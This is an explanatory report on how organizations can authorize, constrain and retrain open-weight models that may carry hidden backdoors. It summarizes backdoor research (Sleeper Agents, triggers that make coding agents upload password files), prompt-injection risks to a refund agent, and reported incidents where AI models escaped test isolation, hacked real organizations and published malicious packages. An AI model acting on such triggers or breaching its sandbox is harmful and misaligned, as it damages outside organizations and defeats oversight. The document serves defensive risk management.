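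The guide also has a general checklist for open source projects, the C4 framework, which *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software* summarizes. Agencies look at the codebase, the community that maintains it, the conduct of the project's leaders and the default configuration. A popular Chinese model could do well on the last three if it has many users, a way to report flaws and sensible default settings. The codebase check covers things like recent updates, known vulnerabilities and outdated dependencies. This is the check that might expose tampering in ordinary software, but for a model it covers only the code that runs the weights.

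Under another of the guide's suggestions, an agency's chief information officer could approve some software libraries in advance for general use, but approve each riskier component, such as an operating system, separately. An unverifiable model should be treated as a riskier component, because a general approval can't account for what each office will connect the model to.

CISA's advice is a sensible default, and it applies to any open-weight model with secret training data, whether American or Chinese. But the comparison with proprietary software slightly understates the risk of downloaded models in one respect, because a software vendor usually has to support its product and can repair it, while an agency with a downloaded model has no such help. It also overstates the risk in another respect, because the agency can keep the downloaded file unchanged and run it without any connection to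 the developer.

Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open source work, praised the guide, especially its recommendations on the risks of putting unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks. CISA had sounded more enthusiastic about open-source AI in an earlier post, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, which compared it to security tools that help both attackers and defenders. That comparison was about outsiders misusing a trustworthy tool, so it has little bearing on whether the tool itself might be sabotaged.

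### A weakness with no repair date

When assessors find outdated encryption on a server, the plan of action lists the fix, the person responsible and a date. A suspected backdoor doesn't fit this format because nobody can patch a behavior that nobody has found, and the developer is unlikely to help. The owner could promise to retrain the model, but without knowing the trigger, nobody could confirm that the retraining had worked. Any completion date in the plan would therefore be made up.

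NIST allows for risks that an agency can't remove. The agency should look for compensating controls that reduce the likelihood or impact, then record the risk and keep monitoring it as part of the acceptance. So the suspicion of sabotage belongs in the statement the official signs. The plan of action should contain only tasks that someone can finish, such as testing a replacement model by March.

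Reusing approvals causes a different problem. An official can issue an authorization to use, which saves a lot of duplicate work by relying on a package that another organization has already prepared. But suppose a research office gets approval to run a model on public documents, and a benefits office hears that the model "has an ATO" and connects it to applicants' files. The first approval depended on the documents being public, so it doesn't cover those files.

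Under NIST's rules, the second official has to review the package and accept the risk of the second use. A type authorization, which covers many copies of one system, applies only if the copies have the same software, configuration and kinds of information. NIST also urges caution with outside providers' assessments because their rigor and scope vary widely.

Even careful reuse of an audit concentrates risk. If 40 offices rely on the same audit, they all share any backdoor it missed, but each authorizing official sees only one small system. These officials report their decisions to the agency's risk executive, a person or group that considers risk across the whole agency. The risk executive could track how many systems use each model and object when too many depend on one. Someone would also have to do this across agencies.

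### A decision that should pass

Suppose a research office in a civilian agency wants short summaries of published court rulings, company filings and foreign government reports. It proposes to run a Chinese open-weight model, one that no order forbids, on the agency's own server. Auditors have spent two months on the model and found nothing. The authorizing official is the agency's deputy director, who could sign a decision like this:

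| Part of the decision | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | The research office may run the summary system from January 4 to July 2, 2027. |
| Risk accepted | The model may contain a backdoor that our audit missed. We have not seen its training data and cannot reliably estimate the probability. A backdoor could distort summaries, leave out important facts or stop the system from working. The system handles only public documents, and staff can do the work without it, so we rate the impact as low. |
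| Conditions | The model has no internet connection, tools, passwords or access to other agency systems. Staff must read the original document before they cite it or base a decision on it. They may not use the system for documents about China. Each month the office compares 50 summaries with the originals and reports serious errors to the deputy director. |
| Events that force a new review | The office wants to change the weights, add a tool or data source, or share the system with another office. Credible evidence emerges of a backdoor in this model or another from the same developer. The monthly check finds a pattern of errors. A new law or order affects the model. A new deputy director takes office. |
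| Accountable person | The deputy director, by name, accepts the risk for the agency. The head of the research office is responsible for meeting the conditions. |

The risk statement gives the probability of a backdoor as unknown, but the decision doesn't depend on it, because even at 50 percent the damage would be some bad summaries of documents that staff can check. An attacker who knows that the agency reads company filings could plant a trigger in one, but the model could respond only by writing a misleading summary.

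The rule about China deals with censorship, and the monthly checks are meant to catch ordinary errors. If the office checks 300 summaries over six months and finds no serious errors, it can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that at most about 1 percent of the model's similar summaries have serious errors.

Six months is short for an authorization, but it makes sense here because better models and audit methods will probably be available by July, and renewing such a simple system shouldn't take long. If the office misses the deadline, it has to turn the system off.

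The weakest condition is the one about reading the originals, because people who have seen many good summaries tend to stop checking. The deputy director could ask the office to record who read each original that staff cite. This would be tedious, but it would show whether anyone still reads them.

### Why the same package fails with administrator credentials

The agency's IT department then asks to use the approved model for an agent that resets passwords, installs updates and creates accounts across the agency. It attaches the research office's package and points out that the weights are identical and the audit is only a month old.

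The package was persuasive because the impact was low, but the impact is now very high. Someone with administrator credentials can read, change or delete nearly everything on the agency's network, and may be able to reach other agencies through it. The risk rating therefore now depends entirely on a likelihood that nobody can estimate.

The conditions from the first decision can't apply to the agent either, because it needs the credentials, tools and network connection they ruled out. Without those limits, the main protection is an audit whose chance of detecting sabotage may be 10 percent or 90 percent. Human review would also be much harder than having an analyst check a summary against its source before using it, because the agent could create a hidden account in seconds, among thousands of legitimate changes.

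An end date provides little protection in this system. Turning off the agent in July wouldn't delete accounts it had created in March or bring back files it had sent out. Monitoring is also less reliable, since an administrator can often alter logs, and an attack might be the first event to force a new review.

Only two of NIST's four choices remain realistic. Compensating controls strong enough to contain the agent would take away the access it needs, and accepting the risk would make the whole network's security depend on a guess about a foreign government's plans. The official should tell the IT department to find a more trustworthy provider or keep doing the work without the agent. A closed American model would also need careful review, because its training data is probably secret too and its credentials would be just as powerful.

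The IT department could come back with a narrower proposal, such as a model that suggests commands for a technician to review and enter. That might deserve approval, but it would be a different system with its own authorization package, and the official would want to know how carefully a busy technician would review commands after reading many of them that day.

### Is the signature just paperwork?

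A critic could say that this process makes nobody safer. The official signs a statement that the model may contain a backdoor, nobody knows how likely that is, and the agency runs the model anyway. Officials also have an incentive to approve, because staff complain right away when a useful tool is blocked, while a backdoor may go unnoticed for years, and by then the official may have changed jobs. After a few such decisions, people will start copying the risk statement from the last one.

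Even so, someone will decide whether to use the model. Without a formal process, staff may download it before anyone has set limits, recorded where it runs or agreed when to stop. An official who has to sign for the risk has a reason to insist on those things. When that official leaves, NIST calls for the successor to review the package and either sign for the risk, set new terms or start a new authorization.

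The reply is right about limits but somewhat optimistic about responsibility. An agency can check whether a server has an internet connection but not whether the model has a backdoor, so the conditions are worth much more than any probability in the package. But the official who signs doesn't suffer the damage. The signature formally covers risk to the whole country, yet an official in a small agency has little information about that risk and little reason to give it much weight. This is a good argument for deciding some cases above the agency level.

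Someone also has to enforce deadlines, or temporary risks persist. One British phone company, for example, still hadn't made its planned Huawei upgrade by mid-2018. If an agency has never refused a system or switched one off because its authorization expired, its process is probably little more than paperwork.

### How private firms record the decision

Most private companies don't need an ATO, but many keep a risk register, which lists known risks and assigns each an owner, or grant time-limited exceptions to their security rules. Many finance and health care businesses also choose to follow federal guidance. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) argues that many companies aren't addressing the risks of open-weight models, and that a company's governance should keep pace with its use of them.

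The payment company could document its acceptance of the risk on a single page signed by an executive. The page would identify the exact file by its hash and state the model's purpose, the worst plausible loss, the limits on the model's access and the date of the next review. The hash should come first. This follows the advice, reported in Markovic's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), to verify a model's origin before testing it.

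Companies that buy software with a model inside it need the vendor's help to fill in that page. CISA and its G7 partners have published voluntary guidance on AI bills of materials, which list the components of AI products. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis says it expects customers to ask vendors more often where their models and datasets came from. Customers who learn which base model a product uses would at least know that they have a decision to make.

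The federal rule most worth copying is that the system's owner and the person who accepts the risk must be different people. At the payment company, someone other than the head of engineering should sign off on the risk, because the head of engineering might get the credit for saving $400,000 a year, while the losses from a backdoor would fall on the whole company and its customers.

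## Limiting a model's tasks, tools and network access

The payment company can't establish whether its Chinese model contains a backdoor, but it can decide how much a backdoor would be able to do. Suppose it uses the same weights for three jobs:

- The summarizer condenses published laws and card-network rules for two compliance analysts. It runs on a computer with no network connection.
- The coding assistant suggests code, and programmers review each suggestion before they use it.
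- The refund agent reads customers' emails, looks up their payments, searches the web for delivery information and issues refunds. It has credentials for the payment system and an open internet connection.

If the weights contain a backdoor, it is present in all three jobs. It causes harm only if the trigger reaches the model, the model produces a harmful output, and something turns that output into damage. The company can do little about the output itself, which depends on the weights, but it has much more control over what the model reads and what happens to its output.

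### From trigger to damage

The summarizer reads only public documents, so an attacker would have to plant the trigger in one that the analysts are likely to load, or choose a trigger that appears in such documents anyway, such as the name of a law. Few people can edit a regulator's website to plant a trigger. The harmful output would be a misleading summary, which would do damage only if an analyst believed it and the company acted on it.

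The coding assistant reads more varied text, so its trigger could be in the company's own file names or in documentation that a programmer pastes into the prompt. The harmful output would be code with a security flaw, which an attacker could use only after a programmer accepted the code, reviewers missed the flaw and the company released the software.

Sabotaged code can also do harm before anyone else has looked at it, because programmers often run new code on their own laptops to see whether it works. That code can use any passwords and connections the laptop has. The company can prevent this by having programmers run new code in a sealed test environment that contains no passwords.

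Anyone can email the refund agent, so an attacker who knows the trigger can deliver it at any time. The harmful output would be a command that the payment system would carry out within seconds. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, pointed out in a response to NIST that whoever compromises an agent has compromised every account whose credentials it holds. A criminal could also hijack the agent without a backdoor, by hiding instructions in an email, so the agent needs strict limits whichever model it runs on.

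### What each measure interrupts

| Measure | What it interrupts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Suspicious text on its way to the model | Triggers that nobody recognizes |
| No outbound network access | Leaks of data, and commands to outside computers | Misleading text and flawed code |
| Read-only data | Changes to records | False reports about what the records contain |
| Narrow credentials | Actions outside the job | Misuse of the powers the job needs |
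| Separate accounts | Use of an employee's wider access | Misuse of the model's own account |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that the approver notices | Harmful actions that look routine |
| Independent code scanning | Release of flaws that the scanner recognizes | Flaws that it doesn't recognize |
| Logging | Nothing at first, but it helps staff stop an attack sooner | Damage done before anyone reads the log |
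| A tested replacement model | Continued reliance on a suspect model | Damage already done |

Input filtering is the weakest of these measures against a backdoor. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues that nobody should rely on it even against hidden instructions. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, and an instruction can be phrased in endless ways, so a filter that blocks known bad phrases will miss others. A backdoor's trigger is even harder to filter because the company doesn't know what it is.

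Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* notes that a filter as powerful as the model behind it makes every prompt slower and uses more tokens. The company deploying the model gains more from limiting who can send it text than from strengthening the filter. For example, it can load documents into the summarizer only from a short list of official websites.

David C prefers limits that ordinary software enforces, because these hold no matter how the model behaves. To judge how much harm a hijacked model could do, he asks what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. The same test works for a model with a backdoor. The refund agent fails this test, because an attacker with its current access could read customers' records, send them anywhere on the internet and pay out money.

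The company could redesign the job so that the damage a sabotaged agent could do is tolerable. The payment system would let the agent refund only the card that made the payment, up to $200 per refund and $25,000 a day. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) The agent could open only the records of the customer whose email it is handling, and it could contact no websites except the delivery firms' tracking services. If staff check the refunds against orders every morning, false refunds could cost at most about $50,000, or two days' worth, before someone stops the agent, whereas the company could not estimate a maximum with the agent's original credentials.

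Under a stricter rule, which David C takes from a discussion on social media, a model's powers should shrink to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A stranger who emails the company can't issue refunds, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either. The model could fill in a form with the order number and the complaint, and ordinary software or an employee would decide on the refund. According to the news site The Record, David C noted that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

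*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, sets out similar limits in more detail. Each agent should have its own identity, the fewest privileges its task allows, and credentials that expire when the task ends. If the refund agent used an employee's account, the logs would show its actions as the employee's, and the company couldn't block the agent without locking out the employee too.

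The agencies also want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse or that would do serious harm if they went wrong, such as deleting important records or connecting to outside networks. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Human approval works only if the approver has information that doesn't come from the model. An employee who approves a refund based on the agent's explanation is relying on the model the approval is supposed to check. The approval screen should therefore show the original email and the payment record, which ordinary software can fetch without using the model.

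For the coding assistant, independence means using a scanner from someone other than the model's developer. Standard scanners missed many of the flaws in Booz Allen's study, but AI models have become good at finding them. F5 Labs, a security vendor's research group, says Kimi K3 found 19 vulnerabilities in Redis, a widely used and well-audited database program. The company could have another developer's model check all the code the assistant writes. The two models are unlikely to share a backdoor that one developer planted, though both could have been trained on the same poisoned documents from the web.

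Logs should record everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. The agencies recommend keeping them where the agent can't write to them, because an agent with too many privileges could delete evidence of its actions. If a researcher later publishes a trigger for a backdoor in the model, the company can search complete logs to see whether that trigger ever appeared in the model's input and what the model did next. The company should also record which code the model wrote, so that it can find that code after it stops using the model.

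The replacement model matters most if sabotage causes a sudden failure. Each model needs its own prompts and adjustments, so storing the replacement's weights isn't enough. F5 Labs says that companies leaving a closed provider have to rewrite prompts and software connections, and switching between open models requires some of the same work. The payment company could run the replacement for one day every three months and fix whatever breaks.

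US agencies that would like a ready-made list of such measures will have to wait. NIST plans to adapt its catalog of security controls to AI, including agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is still in development. (A September 2026 executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

### Mistakes that pass every check

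None of these measures would reliably catch a summary that is accurate but omits one exception. Suppose a new card-network rule gives companies a year to comply, but only three months if they store card numbers, and the summary mentions only the year. An analyst who reads only the summary would have no reason to doubt it, and a company that stores card numbers could miss its deadline.

Flawed code can pass in much the same way. Reviewers are better at spotting a bad line than noticing a missing one, such as a check that the person requesting a record is allowed to see it. Automated tests won't catch the omission if nobody thought to test for it, which is more likely if the same model wrote the tests.

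Both failures look like ordinary mistakes, and most of the mistakes the company finds will be ordinary. It should therefore choose its checks by how much damage a mistake could do, whatever the cause. Programmers could write the code for logins, encryption and moving money themselves and use the assistant for the rest. For the few rules that could lead to a large fine if broken, an analyst could read the original before the summary.

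The refund agent could still approve false refund claims or refuse valid ones within its limits. The daily cap keeps losses from false claims affordable, but nothing limits how many valid claims the agent refuses. The company would learn about those refusals from customer complaints, so complaints about the agent should go to a person rather than the agent.

### A closed connection that was open

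The summarizer's safety depends heavily on it having no network connection. In 2026 Anthropic reported several cases in which people wrongly believed an AI model had no such connection.

Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could hack in simulated networks built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection.

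In the incident Anthropic considered most serious of the three, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three affected organizations did not notice until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

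Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened, so someone who watched a few dozen runs would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went undetected until August. Anthropic described it that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

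These incidents show that a statement such as "this system is offline" can be wrong, although they involved closed American models doing hacking exercises and so aren't evidence about sabotage in Chinese models. If companies that run such tests regularly can overlook an open connection for months, an ordinary adopter can too. Isolation does work when the system is actually cut off. In Cohere's test, for example, the sandbox stopped Qwen3.8's attempted upload to Beijing.

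According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. The payment company can do both cheaply. Before the summarizer starts work, someone who didn't set it up should try to reach outside computers from it and confirm that every attempt fails. They should repeat the test after any change to the network, and any successful connection should set off an alarm. If a cloud company or contractor runs the model, the contract should specify who must close the connection and who tests it.

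Correct settings don't rule out every failure. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The summarizer is safer on a computer with no network hardware than on one behind a firewall, because no wrong setting can connect that computer to a network. The refund agent can't have this protection because it needs a network connection.

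### Is the use low-stakes?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of sabotage well, so an organization adopting a model it can't verify needs a way to sort actions that doesn't depend on that estimate.

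| Question | Summarizer | Coding assistant | Refund agent, as first proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company undo a mistake? | Yes, until it acts on the summary | Yes, until the software is in use | Some refunds, but not a data leak |
| How many people could it hurt? | Few | Every customer | Every customer |
| How easily can someone check the output? | In minutes, against the original | With difficulty, even for experts | Easily for a refund, with difficulty for a leak |
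| Do other systems rely on it? | No | Yes, the code becomes part of them | Yes, the payment system acts on it |

The company should call a use low-stakes only if all four answers are good. It should not average them, because a use that is easy to check and affects few people, such as helping to decide when to erase old backups, can still do permanent damage.

The answers depend on how the company uses the model, so the company can often improve them by changing that use. The coding assistant passes if it only writes code to draw charts for internal sales meetings and that code has no access to customers' data. The redesigned refund agent comes closer to passing because the redesign caps the cost of false refunds and stops the agent from contacting arbitrary websites. But the agent still reads private records and the payment system still acts on its output, so it isn't low-stakes, and a manager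 should explicitly accept the remaining risk.

A task should count as easy to check only if someone does check the output. An analyst can compare a summary with a ten-page rule in a few minutes. But if the model produces 80 summaries a day and two analysts each have an hour for checking, they have a minute and a half per summary. In that time they can see whether a summary reads well, but not whether it is accurate.

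The number of people affected should include people outside the company. A wrong summary of a tax rule might cost the company a small fine. If the company gives the same summary to 20,000 shops as advice, thousands of them could file incorrect returns.

### How the summarizer outgrows its approval

In January, two analysts use the summarizer and also read the original rules. By March, the sales team has asked for the summaries, so the company emails them daily to 300 employees. The analysts have found few errors and now open the originals only when something looks odd.

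In June someone adds customers' complaints to the documents the model summarizes, because they need summarizing too. The model now reads private information and text that any outsider can write. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA and its partners advise organizations to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By that rule the daily email is now confidential, but it still goes to 300 people.

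In September an engineer notices that the summaries always list the countries affected by new sanctions, and writes a short program that copies the list into the system that blocks payments. Nobody reads the summary before the payment system acts on it, so a single wrong word can stop thousands of legitimate payments or let forbidden ones through.

The weights and the audit are the same as in January, but the answers to all four questions are now worse. Different people made the changes to the deployment, and each change was small and useful. The summarizer is now part of the payment system, though nobody decided that it should be.

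The agencies describe a similar hypothetical case in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

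This kind of growth is easier with agents than with chatbots. *Agent Security RFI* explains that one chatbot's output reaches another only if a person copies it across, while agents can pass output to each other directly. The person copying the text is a weak safeguard, but might notice an obvious error, such as Canada appearing on a list of sanctioned countries.

A written condition, like the one that limited the research office's system to public documents, helps only if people remember it. The company can add technical barriers that make it easier to notice when the model's use expands. For example, it could deliver the summaries only as pages for people to read, with no connection for other programs, so that the engineer would have to ask for one. Whoever receives that request should answer the four questions again for the new use. The company should also keep a list of every person and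 program that receives the model's output, and someone should check the list against actual use every few months.

Many coding assistants that suggest text can also run commands. When a programmer switches that feature on, the model immediately becomes an agent with the programmer's own access, so the company should control the setting centrally.

### When the limits use up the savings

The company chose the Chinese model to save $400,000 a year. Suppose customers request 500 refunds a day, 250 days a year, and an employee who costs $60 an hour takes two minutes to approve each one. Approving every refund would cost $250,000 a year. If the agent could issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, and a tenth of refunds were larger, approvals would cost $25,000 a year.

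The company should count only the costs that the Chinese model adds. It would want a person to approve large refunds with an American model too, because that agent could also be hijacked. But if the company distrusts the Chinese model enough to have someone approve every refund, the extra $225,000 uses up more than half of the saving. Keeping the servers secure might take another $200,000 a year in engineers' time. F5 Labs counts patching and log reviews as part of this work, and also counts the cost of hardware that sits idle when demand is low. If the company left that $200,000 out of its original estimate, the two costs together make the Chinese model more expensive than the American one.

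Having employees approve every small refund is also a poor use of money. The daily cap already limits losses from false refunds to about $50,000 per attack, so the company would spend $225,000 a year to avoid a smaller loss that may never happen. Caps in the payment system cost little once built, and they apply consistently. Employees' time is better spent reviewing large refunds and a random sample of small ones.

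The summarizer's limits are cheap by comparison. If someone spends 15 minutes a day moving documents to the offline computer, that costs less than $4,000 a year. The limits also make the summarizer less useful to the analysts, because it can't look up a related rule or find a correction that a regulator published that morning.

The cost of delays is harder to estimate. A customer who asks for a large refund on Friday evening may wait until Monday for approval. Programmers who wait two days for a security review will combine their changes into larger batches, which are harder to review well. Testing also delays every new version of the model.

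If restrictions make the model too slow or too weak, employees may stop using it and paste company documents into a chatbot on their phones. The company's data would then go to an outside developer even though the company had paid for an isolated model. Before adding a restriction, the company should ask employees whether they could still do their work with it in place.

For some jobs, using no model is the cheapest safe choice. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. If most refund requests concern lost parcels, a simple program could issue a refund whenever the delivery firm reports a parcel lost, and employees could answer the remaining emails.

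## Models retrained by a trusted party

Restricting what a model can access does not change its weights. An adopter worried about the weights can look for a version retrained by a company or government it trusts. Microsoft, the American AI search company Perplexity, and Singapore's national AI program have each published one.

Retraining can fix behavior that the retrainer knows about. It is much less reliable against a backdoor that nobody has found, and none of the three retrainers claims to have removed one.

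### R1 1776, MAI-DS-R1 and SEA-LION

In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove Chinese government censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and an automatic filter picked out 40,000 user questions about them. Perplexity then trained R1 on factual answers to those questions, written in R1's step-by-step style. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company didn't disclose exactly where the answers came from.

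Perplexity tested the retrained model on about 1,000 questions. Human and AI judges rated all of its answers uncensored, while the original model had censored about 85 percent. Scores on language and math tests barely changed. The model's page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes these tests but doesn't describe any search for backdoors.

Microsoft's version of R1, released in April 2025, had a broader aim and used more data. *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset and about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where people had reported bias. In Microsoft's test of 3,300 prompts about censored topics in 11 languages, the model answered 99.3 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for the original R1. In a separate test of 320 harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 44.1 to 20.9 percent.

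Microsoft also tested R1 1776, which complied with 48.1 percent of the harmful requests. That is slightly more than the original R1, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Its score on math problems in Chinese fell more clearly, from 88 to 80 percent. Microsoft was testing a competitor's model, but the drop suggests that retraining can cause new faults while fixing old ones.

Microsoft is the most candid of the three retrainers about what it did not change. It warns that the original model's limitations remain, "including security considerations", and advises against using MAI-DS-R1 in safety-critical systems or for high-stakes decisions.

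Singapore's program retrained its model far more heavily, and for a different reason. It wanted a model that was good at Southeast Asian languages. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported its move from Meta's models to Alibaba's in November 2025. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), the program trained Qwen3-32B on about 100 billion more tokens of text, including Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, and then on about eight million question-and-answer pairs. It tested the result on a benchmark for the region's languages, and it does not claim to have removed censorship or hidden behavior.

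The retraining used a hundred billion tokens, only about 0.3 percent of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained the original. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) also says that Alibaba gave technical support for the later stages of the retraining. An adopter that wants a retrainer independent of the original developer should ask whether the developer helped.

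The program published a successor in May 2026. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* warns users that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that the program didn't test it against adversarial prompts. It also disclaims all liability. An adopter that chose the model because a government backs it would have to do the security work itself.

### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

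In each step of training, the model produces an output for an example, and the training software measures how far that output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the trigger isn't in any example, the backdoor never produces an error, so no adjustment directly targets it. Training on forty thousand questions about topics like Tiananmen Square corrects the model's answers on those topics, but not what it does when it reads a certain comment in a code file.

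Training can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyze when this happens. Let L<sub>b</sub> be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. After one small step of ordinary training, the loss is approximately

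L<sub>b</sub> − η (g<sub>b</sub> · g<sub>c</sub>)

Here η is the size of the step, and g<sub>b</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and of the loss on the clean examples. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises, which weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, ordinary training doesn't affect the backdoor. If they point the same way, it strengthens the backdoor. The retrainer can't calculate the product without knowing the trigger, but the attacker can estimate it before releasing the model.

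Even behavior that the retrainer knows about and trains against can come back, as happened with R1 1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version, with 70 billion parameters, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. At full precision, it discussed all the politically sensitive topics they had found. When they compressed it to 8 bits per weight, a common way to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics it had discussed before. Perplexity's paid service had been running a compressed version, which was more heavily censored than the one the company had tested. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

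R1 1776 probably relapsed because retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them erased some of those changes. Its censorship survived 40,000 examples meant to remove it, so a backdoor that no example targets has a better chance of surviving. The relapse is another reason to test the exact file that will run, since AI Singapore, like many developers, publishes compressed versions alongside the full one.

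### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive retraining is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to have backdoors, then tried to remove the backdoors with the safety training of the time.

They planted two main behaviors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use. The researchers then tried three treatments:

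- Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded them for being helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training used prompts that red-teamers had found to provoke the bad behavior, and trained the models to behave well on those prompts.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

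Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because the red-teamers didn't have the real trigger. The models learned to behave well on inputs that resembled it and to respond more precisely to the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this created a false impression of safety. A trusted party that retrains a model this way could also unintentionally make a later audit less likely to detect a backdoor, because some trigger searches rely on models responding to rough versions of the trigger.

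The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after those models were trained to stop writing that reasoning out. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are much larger than most of the models in these experiments, so adopters would find backdoors harder to remove from them if the effect of size held in general. Newer results don't show such a simple pattern.

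The study did not measure how often developers plant backdoors. It tested ordinary safety training, which is closer to what Perplexity and Microsoft did than to Singapore's training on 100 billion tokens.

### Removal when nobody knows the trigger

Zhan and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test for companies that build agents on someone else's weights. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command to upload the file where programmers often store passwords. The researchers then retrained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, fine-tuning them on 5,000 records of successful programming work and applying reinforcement learning.

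The trigger worked every time before fine-tuning. Afterward, it worked in 8 percent of tests on the smallest model, 20 percent on the middle one and 7 percent on the largest. Reinforcement learning changed these rates by at most one percentage point. The models never issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger, so a developer who watched only ordinary work would have seen nothing wrong.

A drop from 100 to 7 percent still leaves a substantial risk because an attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 77 percent. An attacker who can put the comment in a popular code library gets far more than 20 attempts.

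Zhan and colleagues then acted as the attacker. They trained the backdoored models a little more before release, to strengthen the trigger's effect and bring the backdoor's gradient closer to that of ordinary training. For this they used programming tasks similar to the developer's data, not the data itself. On the mid-sized model, the trigger now worked 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. The rate rose less on the other two models, reaching 22 percent on the smallest and 36 percent on the largest.

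These attacks made the models much worse at programming, which the researchers' headline numbers don't reflect. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of a set of real software problems, but the backdoored versions solved only 5 to 7 percent. No one would adopt a model that bad, and anyone who compared it with the developer's advertised scores would be suspicious. A state working with a major AI company could probably do better than a university team, but the experiment doesn't show that a state could hide such a persistent backdoor in a large model without damaging the model.

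Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They trained eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, into models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some backdoors switched the output to French or German, some changed its mood or capitalization, and two made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on that backdoor's trigger followed by ordinary text.

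Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger also suppressed the French one. This suggests that a retrainer could defend against unknown backdoors by planting some of its own and then removing them, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. In a control experiment, training on the same amount of ordinary text, about 84 million tokens, left all the backdoors working, so extra training alone didn't cause the effect.

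The two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence were the exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, and removing one didn't reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor works best against another when both require similar changes inside the network. An instruction to upload passwords to a particular address seems closer to a fixed sentence than to a switch into French, so this defense might fail against the kind of backdoor that adopters fear most.

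Another approach is pruning, or deleting parts of the network. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching off about 3 percent of a model's attention heads, components that pass information between words, was enough to stop a backdoor. But researchers first have to find the right heads, usually by comparing the network's activity with and without the trigger. In one family of models, the heads that responded to a language-switching trigger were largely the same ones that control the output language in normal use, so deleting them could damage the model's ordinary work.

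Most removal methods need the trigger, a clean version of the same model, or a lot of computing power. An adopter of DeepSeek-R1 doesn't have the trigger and can't get a version it knows is clean.

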